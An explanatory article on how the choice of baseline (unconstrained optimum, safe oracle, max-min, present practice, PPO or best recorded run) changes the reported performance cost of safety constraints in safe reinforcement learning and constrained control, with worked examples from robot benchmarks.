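# Choosing the Baseline When Measuring the Performance Cost of Safety Constraints

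## What the cost of safety is and what it can be measured against

The cost of safety is the performance a system gives up to obey a safety constraint. It arises wherever engineers optimise a machine's behaviour under limits, such as requiring a delivery robot not to run into people or a heating system to keep rooms within a set temperature range. Most of the research comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error while limiting the harm it may do, and constrained control, which computes actions from a mathematical model of the machine. In both fields, researchers state the cost as the gap between the safe system's score and a baseline score. Changing the baseline can turn a large cost into a small one, or into a gain, even if the system stays the same.

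### Policies, returns and constraints

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on what the system has observed so far. After every action the system receives a number called the *reward*, and the sum of rewards over one run of the task (an episode) is the *return*. Many formulations discount later rewards, giving them less weight in the sum. Because chance affects the return, researchers compare policies by their expected return.

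The standard way to add safety is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second number for each step, a violation cost that records harm, such as a collision. (Violation cost measures harm; the cost of safety measures lost performance.) Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy the constraint. In its most popular form the problem is

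$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c$ is its expected total violation cost, and $d$ is the safety budget.

Wachi and colleagues list seven common forms of constraint. For measuring the cost of safety, the main distinction is between an expected budget, a chance constraint and a hard constraint. An expected budget limits the average violation cost, so single episodes may go far over it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of its own guarantee. A chance constraint requires the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode to stay below some level $\delta$. A hard constraint requires that probability to be zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the budget formulation to describe both extremes,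 treating hard safety as a budget of zero and no safety as an infinite budget.

The kind of constraint matters because two systems can give up the same performance for very different protection. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" stops both. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, for a return of 5. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, and its expected return is also 5. Return alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two constraints, although under the limit on expected damage, one episode in six ends with no damage and about one in three ends with more than 5 units.

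Approximating one constraint by another can also reduce performance. Chance constraints are hard to optimise directly, so a common approach is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by assigning $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. Over the $T+1$ steps of an episode, these values add up to the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The probability of having any unsafe step is then also at most $\delta$. However, a policy can meet the chance constraint and still violate the substitute. A policy that spends ten steps in danger in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, meets a 1% chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, ten times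 what the substitute allows. Any performance lost by excluding such policies comes from the approximation rather than from the chance constraint.

Control engineers often use *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans a sequence of actions over a finite horizon, subject to limits, and applies only the first. It then measures where the machine is and plans again. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a cart that must approach a target while keeping a set distance from a wall. At each step, the controller chooses accelerations that minimise a weighted sum of squared distance to the target, squared speed and squared acceleration. After applying the first acceleration, it updates its forecast of where the wall will be. Re-planning cannot always prevent a violation. At 1 metre per second, with maximum braking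 of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop, so if only 0.15 metres remain, no plan keeps the required clearance. A hard limit can therefore force a controller to slow the machine well before it gets near the limit, and that lost speed is also part of the cost of safety.

If disturbances can push the cart off its plan, *robust* MPC plans against stricter limits than the real ones (constraint tightening), while *stochastic* MPC allows a small probability of violation. Lee warns that a guarantee for each predicted step does not automatically hold for the whole run. With 20 steps and independent violations, 95% safety per step would give only a 36% chance of a run without violations. Two controllers with "95% safety" may therefore be subject to quite different constraints, in which case comparing their performance would reveal little about which one loses more performance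 to safety.

Without its limits, the cart poses a *linear-quadratic control* problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, perhaps plus noise, and the objective is to minimise a quadratic penalty. The best controller for this problem is linear in the state. Adding limits generally makes the best controller nonlinear, so some researchers compare safe controllers only with other controllers of a restricted form. Because a lower penalty means better performance, the cost of safety is the safe controller's penalty minus the baseline's.

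### The reference points and their order

Let $\theta$ be the true system and $J(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that act only on past and present observations, and $S(\theta)$ the subset that obeys the constraint when the system is $\theta$. A designer usually knows only that $\theta$ lies in some set $\Theta$ of models still considered possible. Let $S(\Theta)$ be the set of policies that obey the constraint under every model in $\Theta$. The literature uses the following baselines.

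| Baseline | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | $V_{\text{free}}=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi;\theta)$ | The best possible if the constraint did not exist |
| Clairvoyant oracle | $V_{\text{clair}}=\mathbb{E}_w[\max_u R(u,w;\theta)]$ | Chooses the whole action sequence $u$, with total reward $R$, after seeing every future disturbance $w$ |
| Full-knowledge safe oracle | $V_{\text{oracle}}=\max_{\pi\in S(\theta)}J(\pi;\theta)$ | Obeys the constraint and knows the system, but not future random events |
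| Best safe policy in a class $K$ | $V_{K}=\max_{\pi\in K\cap S(\theta)}J(\pi;\theta)$ | The same, for policies of a restricted form |
| Max-min baseline | $V_{\text{mm}}=\max_{\pi\in S(\Theta)}\min_{\theta'\in\Theta}J(\pi;\theta')$ | The highest return that a policy can guarantee while staying safe under every possible model |
| Present practice | $V_{\text{now}}=J(\pi_0;\theta)$ | What the policy now in use achieves |

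The clairvoyant oracle also has a safe version, $V_{\text{clair}}^{\text{safe}}$, which sees the future but must obey the constraint.

Much of the ordering follows from one fact: a maximum over a larger set of policies can't be smaller. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, uses it to show that a learner which stays safe under every possible model can never beat the full-knowledge safe oracle, because every policy open to the learner is open to the oracle as well. The same argument covers foresight. In the terms of *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014), a policy with more information may always ignore the extra part, so the set of policies with foresight contains the set without it. Putting these together gives two chains:

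$$V_{\text{mm}}\le V_{\text{oracle}}\le V_{\text{free}}\le V_{\text{clair}}, \qquad V_K\le V_{\text{oracle}}\le V_{\text{clair}}^{\text{safe}}\le V_{\text{clair}}.$$

The chains hold only if every safe policy in them obeys the same constraint. A clairvoyant oracle that must stay within the budget in every episode may score below a policy without foresight that must do so only on average. The kind of constraint also affects the value of the full-knowledge safe oracle. Saligrama notes that this value is at least as high under a chance constraint as under a hard one, since every policy that satisfies the hard constraint also satisfies the chance constraint. A baseline can also be an upper bound without being a sensible target. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses perfect foresight to bound the value of ordinary policies and notes that the bound can be quite loose.

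The safe clairvoyant oracle can earn more or less than the unconstrained optimum. Neither one's set of available policies includes the other's, because the oracle can use foresight and the unconstrained optimum can ignore the safety constraint. Suppose a robot must choose each morning between two corridors, one of which is blocked at random. Its reward is its speed if it picks the open corridor and zero otherwise. With no speed limit and no foresight, it drives at 10 and picks correctly half the time, for an expected reward of 5. A clairvoyant robot always picks correctly, so it earns 8 under a safety limit of 8, which is more than the unconstrained robot, but only 4 under a limit of 4. The gap between these two baselines therefore combines the gain from foresight with the loss from the constraint, and it can be positive or negative.

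Present practice, meaning the old controller, has no fixed place in the order either. If the old controller is safe in the true system, it can't outperform the full-knowledge safe oracle, but it may do better or worse than the max-min guarantee. If it violates the constraint, it can outperform the safe oracle, and then part of the "cost" of replacing it is the performance lost by no longer violating the constraint.

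Some researchers define safety relative to present practice. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if it performs at least as well as the one now in use, and they look for the policy with the largest improvement under the least favourable model. This resembles the max-min criterion but can recommend a different policy, as one of their examples shows. The present policy returns 2 under the first of two possible models and 1 under the second, option A returns 3 and 1, and option B returns 2 and 2. Max-min picks B, which guarantees a return of 2. But B gains nothing over the present policy under the first model, and A gains nothing under the second. Tossing a fair coin between A and B returns an average of 2.5 under the first model and 1.5 under the second, which is half a unit more than the present policy returns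 under each.

The two criteria lead to the same policy once the designer knows how well present practice performs, because subtracting a known constant doesn't change which policy is best. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies such a case, the risk scores that American judges see when deciding whether to release people before trial. Records already show how well the existing scoring rule performs, so the only unknown is how well a different rule would perform.

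### Splitting the gap

A safe policy $\hat\pi$ that a system has actually learned usually falls short of the unconstrained optimum for several reasons at once. Adding and subtracting the baselines in between separates them. Write $V_{\text{mm}}^{K}$ for the max-min value when the policy must also belong to the class $K$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{free}}-J(\hat\pi;\theta) ={}& \underbrace{(V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{the constraint itself}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{mm}})}_{\text{missing knowledge}} \\
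&+ \underbrace{(V_{\text{mm}}-V_{\text{mm}}^{K})}_{\text{restricted policy form}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{mm}}^{K}-J(\hat\pi;\theta))}_{\text{imperfect learning}} .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the identity holds for any numbers. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

Suppose a robot's reward equals its speed, which can be at most 10. The safe limit is 8 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. The road is dry, but the robot cannot detect this. It has learned to drive at 3, and the controller it replaced drove at 2. The unconstrained optimum is 10, the full-knowledge safe oracle drives at 8, and the max-min baseline is 4, the fastest speed that is safe on both roads. The robot's total gap from the unconstrained optimum is 7, of which 2 comes from the constraint, 4 from not knowing the state of the road, and 1 from imperfect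 learning. Restricted form adds nothing to the gap because the robot can hold any speed, and foresight would not help because nothing random happens during the drive.

| Baseline | Its speed | Gap to the robot's 3 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 10 | 7 | 70% cost |
| Full-knowledge safe oracle | 8 | 5 | 62.5% cost |
| Max-min baseline | 4 | 1 | 25% cost |
| Present practice | 2 | −1 | 50% gain |

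All four results are correct. A reader who sees only the 70% figure might conclude that the safety rule greatly reduces performance, but a robot that knew the road was dry could obey the same rule and lose only 20%.

The 4 results from the speed limits and the robot's ignorance of the road together, so the arithmetic doesn't quite support treating the 2 alone as the "true" cost of safety. Without the limits, the robot would drive at 10 on any road, and its ignorance would not slow it down. A road sensor would recover the 4 and leave the limits in place, while removing the limits would recover both the 4 and the other 2. The split is therefore useful for showing how much a particular improvement would recover, but less useful for attributing the loss to one cause.

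The shares also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the robot's motor has only two settings, 3 and 8. Removing knowledge first gives 4 for missing knowledge, as above, and then 1 for restricted form, because the fastest available speed that is safe on both roads is now 3. Learning is now perfect, so its share falls to zero. If the form is restricted first, a robot that knows the road is dry can still use the setting of 8, so the share for restricted form is 0 and the share for missing knowledge is 5. The total is 7 in either order. I'd therefore be wary of any share reported without the order used to calculate it.

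Only the last of the four terms can be negative. The max-min baseline is the performance that can be guaranteed from what the designer knew at the start, and a learner that safely gathers evidence may do better. If the robot could establish that the road was dry and sped up to 8, its "imperfect learning" term would be −4, cancelling the loss from missing knowledge. In some systems, no safe learner can collect enough evidence to do this.

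Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the gap between their safe policy and the ideal one is at most proportional to the size of the set of outcome models consistent with the data, and that the gap is zero when only one model is consistent. With a finite sample, the bound also includes a term for sampling error and another that grows with the flexibility of the policy class. A narrower class can therefore reduce performance by excluding better policies, but recover some of it by being easier to learn.

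Work on learning algorithms usually reports *regret*, the baseline's performance minus the learner's, summed over time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) measures it against the full-knowledge safe oracle, the best constrained policy with full access to the problem. On the dry road that baseline is 8, so the robot's regret grows by 5 with every step. Regret against this oracle leaves out the performance lost to the constraint itself, so a learner with zero regret would still be driving 2 below the unconstrained optimum. A robot can also lower its regret by violating the constraint. If it speeds at 9 on the dry road, its regret is −1 per step, so regret needs to be reported together with violations.

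### Differences, ratios and units

Losses from successive constraints can be added when they are expressed as differences, but not when each is a percentage of the previous level. The robot's successive losses are 20% (from 10 to 8), 50% (from 8 to 4) and 25% (from 4 to 3), which sum to 95%, although the total loss is 70%. Multiplying the fractions that remain gives the correct result, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, and 3 is 0.3 of the original 10.

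A ratio also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding a fixed bonus of 10 to both scores raises the robot's score from 3 to 13 and the unconstrained score from 10 to 20. The difference is still 7, but the cost drops from 70% to 35%. If the baseline's score is zero or negative, as often happens when rewards include penalties, a percentage is meaningless. A difference doesn't change when the scale shifts, but it has units, so it can't be compared across tasks without some further convention.

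Changing the measure of performance can change each cause's share of the loss. Someone waiting for a delivery, for example, would presumably care about time rather than speed. Over 100 metres, with speeds in metres per second, the unconstrained optimum takes 10 seconds, the safe oracle 12.5, the max-min baseline 25 and the robot about 33.3. The constraint accounts for 2 of the 7 units of lost speed (29%) but only 2.5 of the 23.3 extra seconds (11%), while the share due to imperfect learning rises from 14% of the lost speed to 36% of the extra time.

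A worked example in Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how the choice of baseline changes the apparent size of the loss from safety. Their safe policy improves welfare by 2.5% over present practice, and the ideal policy would improve it by 4.2%. The safe policy is therefore only about 1.6% worse than the ideal one, but it forgoes about 40% of the available improvement. Both figures are accurate, so a supporter of the method could quote the first and a critic the second.

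### The price of a slightly stricter budget

The *Lagrange multiplier* measures the cost of safety without any outside baseline. Instead of forbidding policies that exceed the budget, one can charge them for violations at a price $\lambda$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

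The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward, and the outer problem adjusts the weight of the safety penalty in that reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) justifies replacing the constraint with a penalty by showing that, under its conditions, both problems have the same optimal value.

At the optimum, the price has a direct meaning. If $V(d)$ is the best return achievable with budget $d$, then under standard regularity conditions

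$$\frac{dV}{dd}=\lambda^*.$$

Tightening the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the return by about $\lambda^*\varepsilon$. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on software agents that search knowledge graphs, applies the formula to budgets for computing resources and interprets the multiplier as the accuracy gained per additional token of text. A multiplier of zero means a slightly stricter budget would not lower the return, to first order.

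Lee works through a small example, minimising $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. The best allowed choice is $x=1$, where the objective is 1 and the multiplier is 2. The multiplier predicts that relaxing the limit to 1.01 will lower the objective by about 0.02, and the exact reduction is 0.0199. Removing the limit lowers the objective by 1, half of what a constant multiplier of 2 would predict, because the multiplier falls steadily to zero as the limit approaches 2. Integrating the multiplier over limits from 1 to 2 gives exactly 1. In the same way, integrating the multiplier of a constrained decision process from the present budget to the point where the budget no longer matters recovers $V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{oracle}}$. A single multiplier gives only the slope at the present budget. Lee adds that the slope can change abruptly when a different constraint starts to bind, and that redundant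 constraints can leave the multiplier without a unique value.

The multiplier also depends on the optimisation problem, including what the problem assumes the system knows. For a robot that knows the road is dry, raising the dry limit from 8 to 9 is worth 1 and raising the wet limit is worth nothing. For a robot that can't tell, raising the dry limit is worth nothing, because the possibility of a wet road already holds it to 4, while each extra unit on the wet limit is worth 1. The value of $\lambda$ shown by a training algorithm measures what relaxing a limit is worth only once the algorithm has converged. Until then, the algorithm is still adjusting $\lambda$, raising it when the current policy exceeds its budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget.

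## Robot navigation benchmarks: scoring safe agents against an agent that ignores safety

Researchers usually test safe reinforcement learning in simulators, where a robot can crash without hurting anyone. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) lists the measures used by Safety Gym and its successors. The main ones are the average return per episode, the average violation cost per episode, and the total violation cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

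A return of 14 means little on its own, since typical returns may be in the tens on one task and in the thousands on another. Benchmarks that let agents practise in the simulator (those built on recorded data score agents differently) therefore compare the safe agent with one trained on the same task without a constraint. The unconstrained agent is usually trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps and ignores safety violations. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an older, related algorithm, explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities. PPO-Lagrangian adds to PPO a penalty for violations, weighted by the adjustable $\lambda$ described in the previous section.

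### From returns to scores

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. In their velocity tasks, for example, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward by running forward but must respect a speed limit. The safety budget is 25 per episode, and each published result averages ten evaluation runs over several random seeds (independent repetitions of training). For a trained policy $\hat\pi$, the two scores are

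$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r(\hat\pi)}{J_r(\pi_{\text{PPO}})},\qquad \bar J_c=\frac{J_c(\hat\pi)}{25}.$$

An agent meets the constraint if $\bar J_c\le 1$, and a natural reading of $1-\bar J_r$ is the performance lost to safety. In one comparison, Ji and colleagues also divide the average return score by the average violation score. That ratio favours agents that use less of their violation budget, although the constrained problem only requires them to stay within it.

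Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, use TRPO as the reference. They also build every safe algorithm in the comparison on TRPO, so that differences in score reflect the safety component and not the learning algorithm underneath. Their 72 test suites combine robots such as drones, arms and walkers with tasks such as chasing moving targets. The target violation cost is zero, so dividing by the limit is impossible, and they divide by TRPO's violation cost instead:

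$$\bar J_r=\min\!\left(\frac{J_r(\hat\pi)}{J_r(\pi_{\text{TRPO}})},\,1\right),\qquad \bar J_c=\frac{J_c(\hat\pi)}{J_c(\pi_{\text{TRPO}})}.$$

A violation score of 0.2 means the agent causes 80% less harm than TRPO, but it still fails if the target is zero. Zhao and colleagues found that current safe algorithms struggle to reach zero violations even when zero is the stated target.

The cap at 1 also makes the average performance loss from safety look larger. If an algorithm earns 1.4 times TRPO's return on one task and 0.6 times on another, its average is 1 without the cap, which means no loss, and 0.8 with it. When some results are negative, Zhao and colleagues first shift all the values in that experiment above zero, which changes the ratios. Suppose TRPO earns 10, one safe algorithm earns 5 and another earns −5. Adding 5 to each raises the first safe algorithm's score from 50% to 67%, only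 because the other safe algorithm did badly.

### One results table, two costs of safety

Ji and colleagues report that on the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower violation cost and 45% lower return than PPO. Readers can use their table of raw returns to repeat the calculation with a second baseline, the best algorithm that stayed within the limit on each task.

| Simulated robot | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Best within the limit | Loss against PPO | Loss against best within the limit |
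|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,900 | 3,222 | 3,297 | 45% | 2% |
| Half-cheetah | 7,014 | 3,025 | 3,337 | 57% | 9% |
| Hopper | 2,378 | 1,348 | 1,716 | 43% | 21% |
| Humanoid | 9,118 | 6,587 | 6,621 | 28% | 0.5% |
| Swimmer | 121 | 68 | 109 | 44% | 38% |
| Walker | 6,312 | 2,757 | 3,210 | 56% | 14% |
| Average | | | | 46% | 14% |

(On the swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit, with an average violation cost of 27.7.)

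So PPO-Lagrangian's return is 46% lower than PPO's, but only 14% lower than the best return that any tested algorithm achieved under the same limit. The best compliant algorithms averaged 65% of PPO's return, so about 35 of the 46 percentage points separate PPO from the best known safe agent, and about 11 are particular to PPO-Lagrangian. In the terms of the previous section, the 35 points roughly estimate the loss from the constraint itself, and the 11 points the loss from imperfect learning.

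Someone deciding whether to impose a speed limit needs the comparison with PPO, because the other comparison doesn't measure how much the limit reduces performance. The 14% figure is more useful to someone who has already accepted the limit and is choosing an algorithm.

The second baseline takes the highest of up to eight noisy averages on each task, so it will tend to be too high by luck. It also excludes any algorithm that exceeds the violation limit, even slightly. On a task where a simulated car drives to goals, PPO-Lagrangian earned 14.6 and the best algorithm within the limit earned 18.5, a loss of 21%. Another algorithm earned 27.5 but was over the limit, with a violation cost of 27.3. If the limit had been 28 and the agents had behaved the same way, the loss would have been 47%.

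Using the best compliant algorithm as the baseline instead of PPO can also make PPO-Lagrangian look worse. On the harder version of a task where a simple robot circles inside a boundary, PPO scored 54.4 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 41.6, which is 24% lower. But CPO (constrained policy optimisation, which adds the safety budget to TRPO's update) scored 85.2 while staying within the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian's score is 51% lower than CPO's.

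### Safe agents that beat the reference

CPO's result is 57% higher than PPO's, so by the benchmark's formula, safety has a large negative cost. A true unconstrained optimum could never lose to a safe policy, so PPO simply hadn't found it. Writing $V_{\text{free}}$ for the unconstrained optimum as before, the measured gap is

$$J_r(\pi_{\text{PPO}})-J_r(\hat\pi)=\big(V_{\text{free}}-J_r(\hat\pi)\big)-\big(V_{\text{free}}-J_r(\pi_{\text{PPO}})\big).$$

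The last bracket is PPO's shortfall, which nobody knows for these tasks. A larger shortfall makes safety appear to reduce performance less. CPO also differs from PPO in more than its constraint. Ji and colleagues found that algorithms of CPO's type do relatively well on navigation tasks and relatively poorly on velocity tasks, so part of the 57% is probably a difference between learning algorithms.

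In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the video game Doom, each with three difficulty levels. They trained every algorithm for 500 million steps with five seeds. The agents see only the game's images. PPO-Lagrangian's violation cost settles near 50 in three of the first-level tasks and near 5 in the others because the budgets differ. *HASARD* describes PPO as "setting upper bounds on reward and cost in all environments", but some of its results are exceptions.

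In Armament Burden, the agent collects weapons and carries them back to base. Carrying too much counts as a violation and also slows the agent down. On the second level, PPO earned 4.24 and PPO-Lagrangian 4.50. PPOCost, which subtracts violation cost from reward, earned 7.59 and met the limit. An ideal reward-maximiser would account for the lost speed without any safety signal. I suspect PPO struggled to learn this because rewards arrive only on delivery, while the violation cost gave the other agents earlier feedback.

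A human player averaged 16.85 on the same level, about four times PPO's return, with less than a third of its violation cost. The comparison is imperfect because the human had more controls available and played only ten episodes, but the human also used better strategies. Players can discard heavy weapons far from base in the hope that replacements will appear closer, which none of the trained agents learned to do. Tomilin and colleagues added the human baseline to HASARD to estimate how much reward is achievable within the limit, since the optimal strategy is unknown.

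In HASARD's Precipice Plunge task, the agent must descend a cave without injuring itself. PPO seems a reasonable reference here, but comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian overstates how much return an agent must give up to be safe. On the first level, PPO jumps and earns 243.4, while PPO-Lagrangian earns 147.2, a loss of 40%. PPOCost earns 237.7, only about 2% less than PPO, with almost no fall damage. Most of the 40% loss therefore comes from PPO-Lagrangian's failure to find a careful descent.

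The newer benchmark, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), presents PPO more cautiously, as "a rough sense of the return achievable when safety is ignored". It has eight robot tasks, again with three levels, and a budget of 25. The main results use ten seeds, 500 million training steps and 128 evaluation episodes. For some tasks, PPO's return may not be even a rough guide to what is achievable. On the second level of Point Goal, where a simple robot drives between goals, PPO earned 30.0 and PPO-Lagrangian 16.7, while a safe algorithm called FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's return is therefore 44% below PPO's and 77% below that of FOCOPS.

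### Training time and tuning

The performance lost to safety constraints in these benchmarks also depends on how long the agents train. In HASARD's Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. PPO earned 53.2 on the hardest level. PPO-PID, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts $\lambda$ more responsively, earned 6.65 after 300 million steps and 13.5 after 500 million, which are 87% and 75% below PPO's score. When Tomilin and colleagues kept the same safety rule but divided 300 million steps among the three levels, starting with the easiest, PPO-PID reached 18.8, or 65% below PPO's score.

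A single training setting can have an even larger effect. In CRAX's Point Push, where the robot pushes a block to a goal, PPO earned 64.5 on the first level. In a separate 300-million-step test with the default settings, PPO-Lagrangian earned 25.3, or 61% less. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered the clipping parameter, which restricts how much each update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose to 81.2, 26% more than PPO's, and the agent still stayed within the budget. They did not retune PPO in this test, and it might well have improved too. A fair comparison would give both agents the same tuning effort, but researchers introducing a new safe algorithm have an incentive to tune their own method more.

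The measured performance loss also depends on whether the baseline is PPO or TRPO. On the first level of HASARD's Volcanic Venture, where the agent gathers items among pools of lava, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 30.5, which is 26% less than TRPO and 41% less than PPO. GUARD avoids this ambiguity by building the safe algorithms on the reference algorithm.

A reported performance loss of 10% or 20% from safety constraints may also be due to chance if it is based on a handful of seeds. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated CRAX's first-level experiments with 20 seeds, they found that three seeds would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% either side of the mean, and five seeds about 22%. The ratio of two such means is even less certain.

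### Small denominators and misleading averages

Dividing by PPO's return works badly when that return is close to zero. In Safety-Gymnasium's first-level task of pushing a box with a simple robot, PPO earned 0.82, while an algorithm called RCPO earned 4.35 within the limit, for a score of 5.30. RCPO averages 0.78 across the 20 navigation tasks in the table of scores from Ji and colleagues, but 0.55 without this task. Excluding one task on which PPO learned very little therefore doubles the apparent performance loss from 22% to 45%. On another pushing task, PPO earned 0.50 and PPO-Lagrangian −0.20, so the formula gives a loss of 140%. If PPO's return were negative, worse agents would score higher. For example, an agent with a return of −20 would score 2 against a reference of −10.

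Averages also combine tasks where the constraint restricts the agent with tasks where it doesn't. In CRAX's Humanoid Height, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. On the first level, PPO earned 5,230 with a violation cost of 20.2, which is within the limit of 25 even though PPO ignores the constraint. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,793, so the formula gives a 47% performance loss from safety on a task where the reference agent was already safe. On Walker Pathway, the other first-level task where PPO met the limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 9% more than PPO. PPO-Lagrangian's average loss is 31% over all eight first-level tasks and 35% over the six where PPO broke the limit.

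Leaving out tasks where PPO is safe doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the behavior of one trained agent isn't enough to establish whether a constraint matters at the optimum. A stronger unconstrained agent might break the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that SAC, another standard algorithm that ignores safety, did exceed it on Humanoid Height.

To measure learning speed, Tomilin and colleagues divide by the best final return among the constrained methods instead of PPO's. They argue that using PPO would push every constrained method's score towards zero on tasks where safety greatly reduces return. But their choice means that the best method scores close to 1 by construction, and adding a better algorithm lowers the other methods' scores.

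### Changing the budget

Another way to measure how much performance safety constraints sacrifice is to train the same algorithm under several budgets. Tomilin and colleagues did this with PPO-Lagrangian on HASARD's first level, using one budget above the default and one below it. Stricter budgets lowered the return on every task, but on some tasks the change in return was out of proportion to the change in budget. In the CRAX experiments, Tomilin and colleagues used budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and found that tightening the budget by 10 lowered the return substantially more than loosening it by 10 raised it. This would be expected if the multiplier, the extra return from one more unit of budget, falls as the budget grows.

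PPO-Lagrangian's weaknesses affect these comparisons, though PPO's don't. If PPO-Lagrangian learns less well under a tight budget, some of the lost return comes from poor learning, and a better algorithm might recover that part.

A hard constraint can also change the reference agent's behavior. In the hard version of Precipice Plunge, any fall damage ends the episode. PPO's return drops from 243.4 to 38.4 because its first jump ends the episode, while PPO-Lagrangian learns to climb down and gets 194.4. PPO is still not instructed to be safe, but it can no longer ignore safety, so its return no longer estimates performance without the constraint.

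### Why benchmarks keep using it

The main argument for a trained reference is practical. The best policy, safe or unconstrained, is unknown for almost all of these tasks, but anyone with the code can train PPO on the same simulator for the same number of steps and check the published ratio. This works only if the set-up is the same. PPOCost with a penalty weight of 1 earned 5.47 on the first level of Armament Burden in HASARD's main results, but 0.13 in a separate test of penalty weights. Publishing the raw returns and violation costs alongside the scores, as Ji and colleagues do, at least lets readers substitute another baseline.

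An unconstrained agent can also help show whether a task can be learned at all. When Tomilin and colleagues trained CRAX agents from camera images, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. Without PPO in the comparison, readers could easily blame the safety constraint for those failures.

Researchers can get a better baseline by designing a task simple enough to solve. In Circle2D, a small test environment from Eckel and colleagues, an agent tries to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden region, and the best safe return is between about −11 and −12. On the two hardest levels, none of the five algorithms tested converged safely to that range. The best compliant algorithm would therefore have been too low a baseline on those levels, and researchers cannot tell how often this happens on the larger benchmarks.

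## Recorded data and learned constraints: the best return seen and the oracle told the rule

The benchmark agents above could practise in a simulator, but some systems have to learn from recordings of earlier runs because practising would be too dangerous or expensive. This is *offline* reinforcement learning, and one of its safety benchmarks, DSRL, scores each policy against the highest return in the recordings. In other work, an algorithm has to infer the safety rule itself from people's judgements. Researchers usually use an "oracle", an agent that is given the rule, as the baseline there.

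### The best recorded run

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released DSRL with more than 75,000 recorded runs of 38 tasks. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a similar collection called Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator called MetaDrive. To get varied recordings, Liu and colleagues trained several safe algorithms on each task while gradually raising or lowering the safety budget. An algorithm under test learns from the recordings alone, and its finished policy $\hat\pi$ then runs in the simulator and receives two scores:

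$$\text{return score}=100\times\frac{J_r(\hat\pi)-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad \text{violation score}=\frac{J_c(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon}{d+\varepsilon}.$$

$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest returns recorded for the task, $d$ is the safety budget, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A policy counts as safe if its violation score is at most 1.

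Subtracting $R_{\min}$ fixes the plain ratio's problem with negative returns, but it makes the score depend on the worst recorded run. If the best run earned 4,000, a policy that earns 3,000 scores 75 when the worst run earned 0, and 50 when the worst run earned 2,000.

The formula does not require the best run to have stayed within the budget. In Liu and colleagues' plots of the recorded runs, the highest returns generally rose with violation cost, most clearly in the Bullet-Safety-Gym and velocity tasks. On the half-cheetah velocity task, recorded violation costs go up to 250, while the budgets are 20, 40 and 80. The best run on tasks like these probably broke the limit, and if so, even the best safe policy may be unable to score 100.

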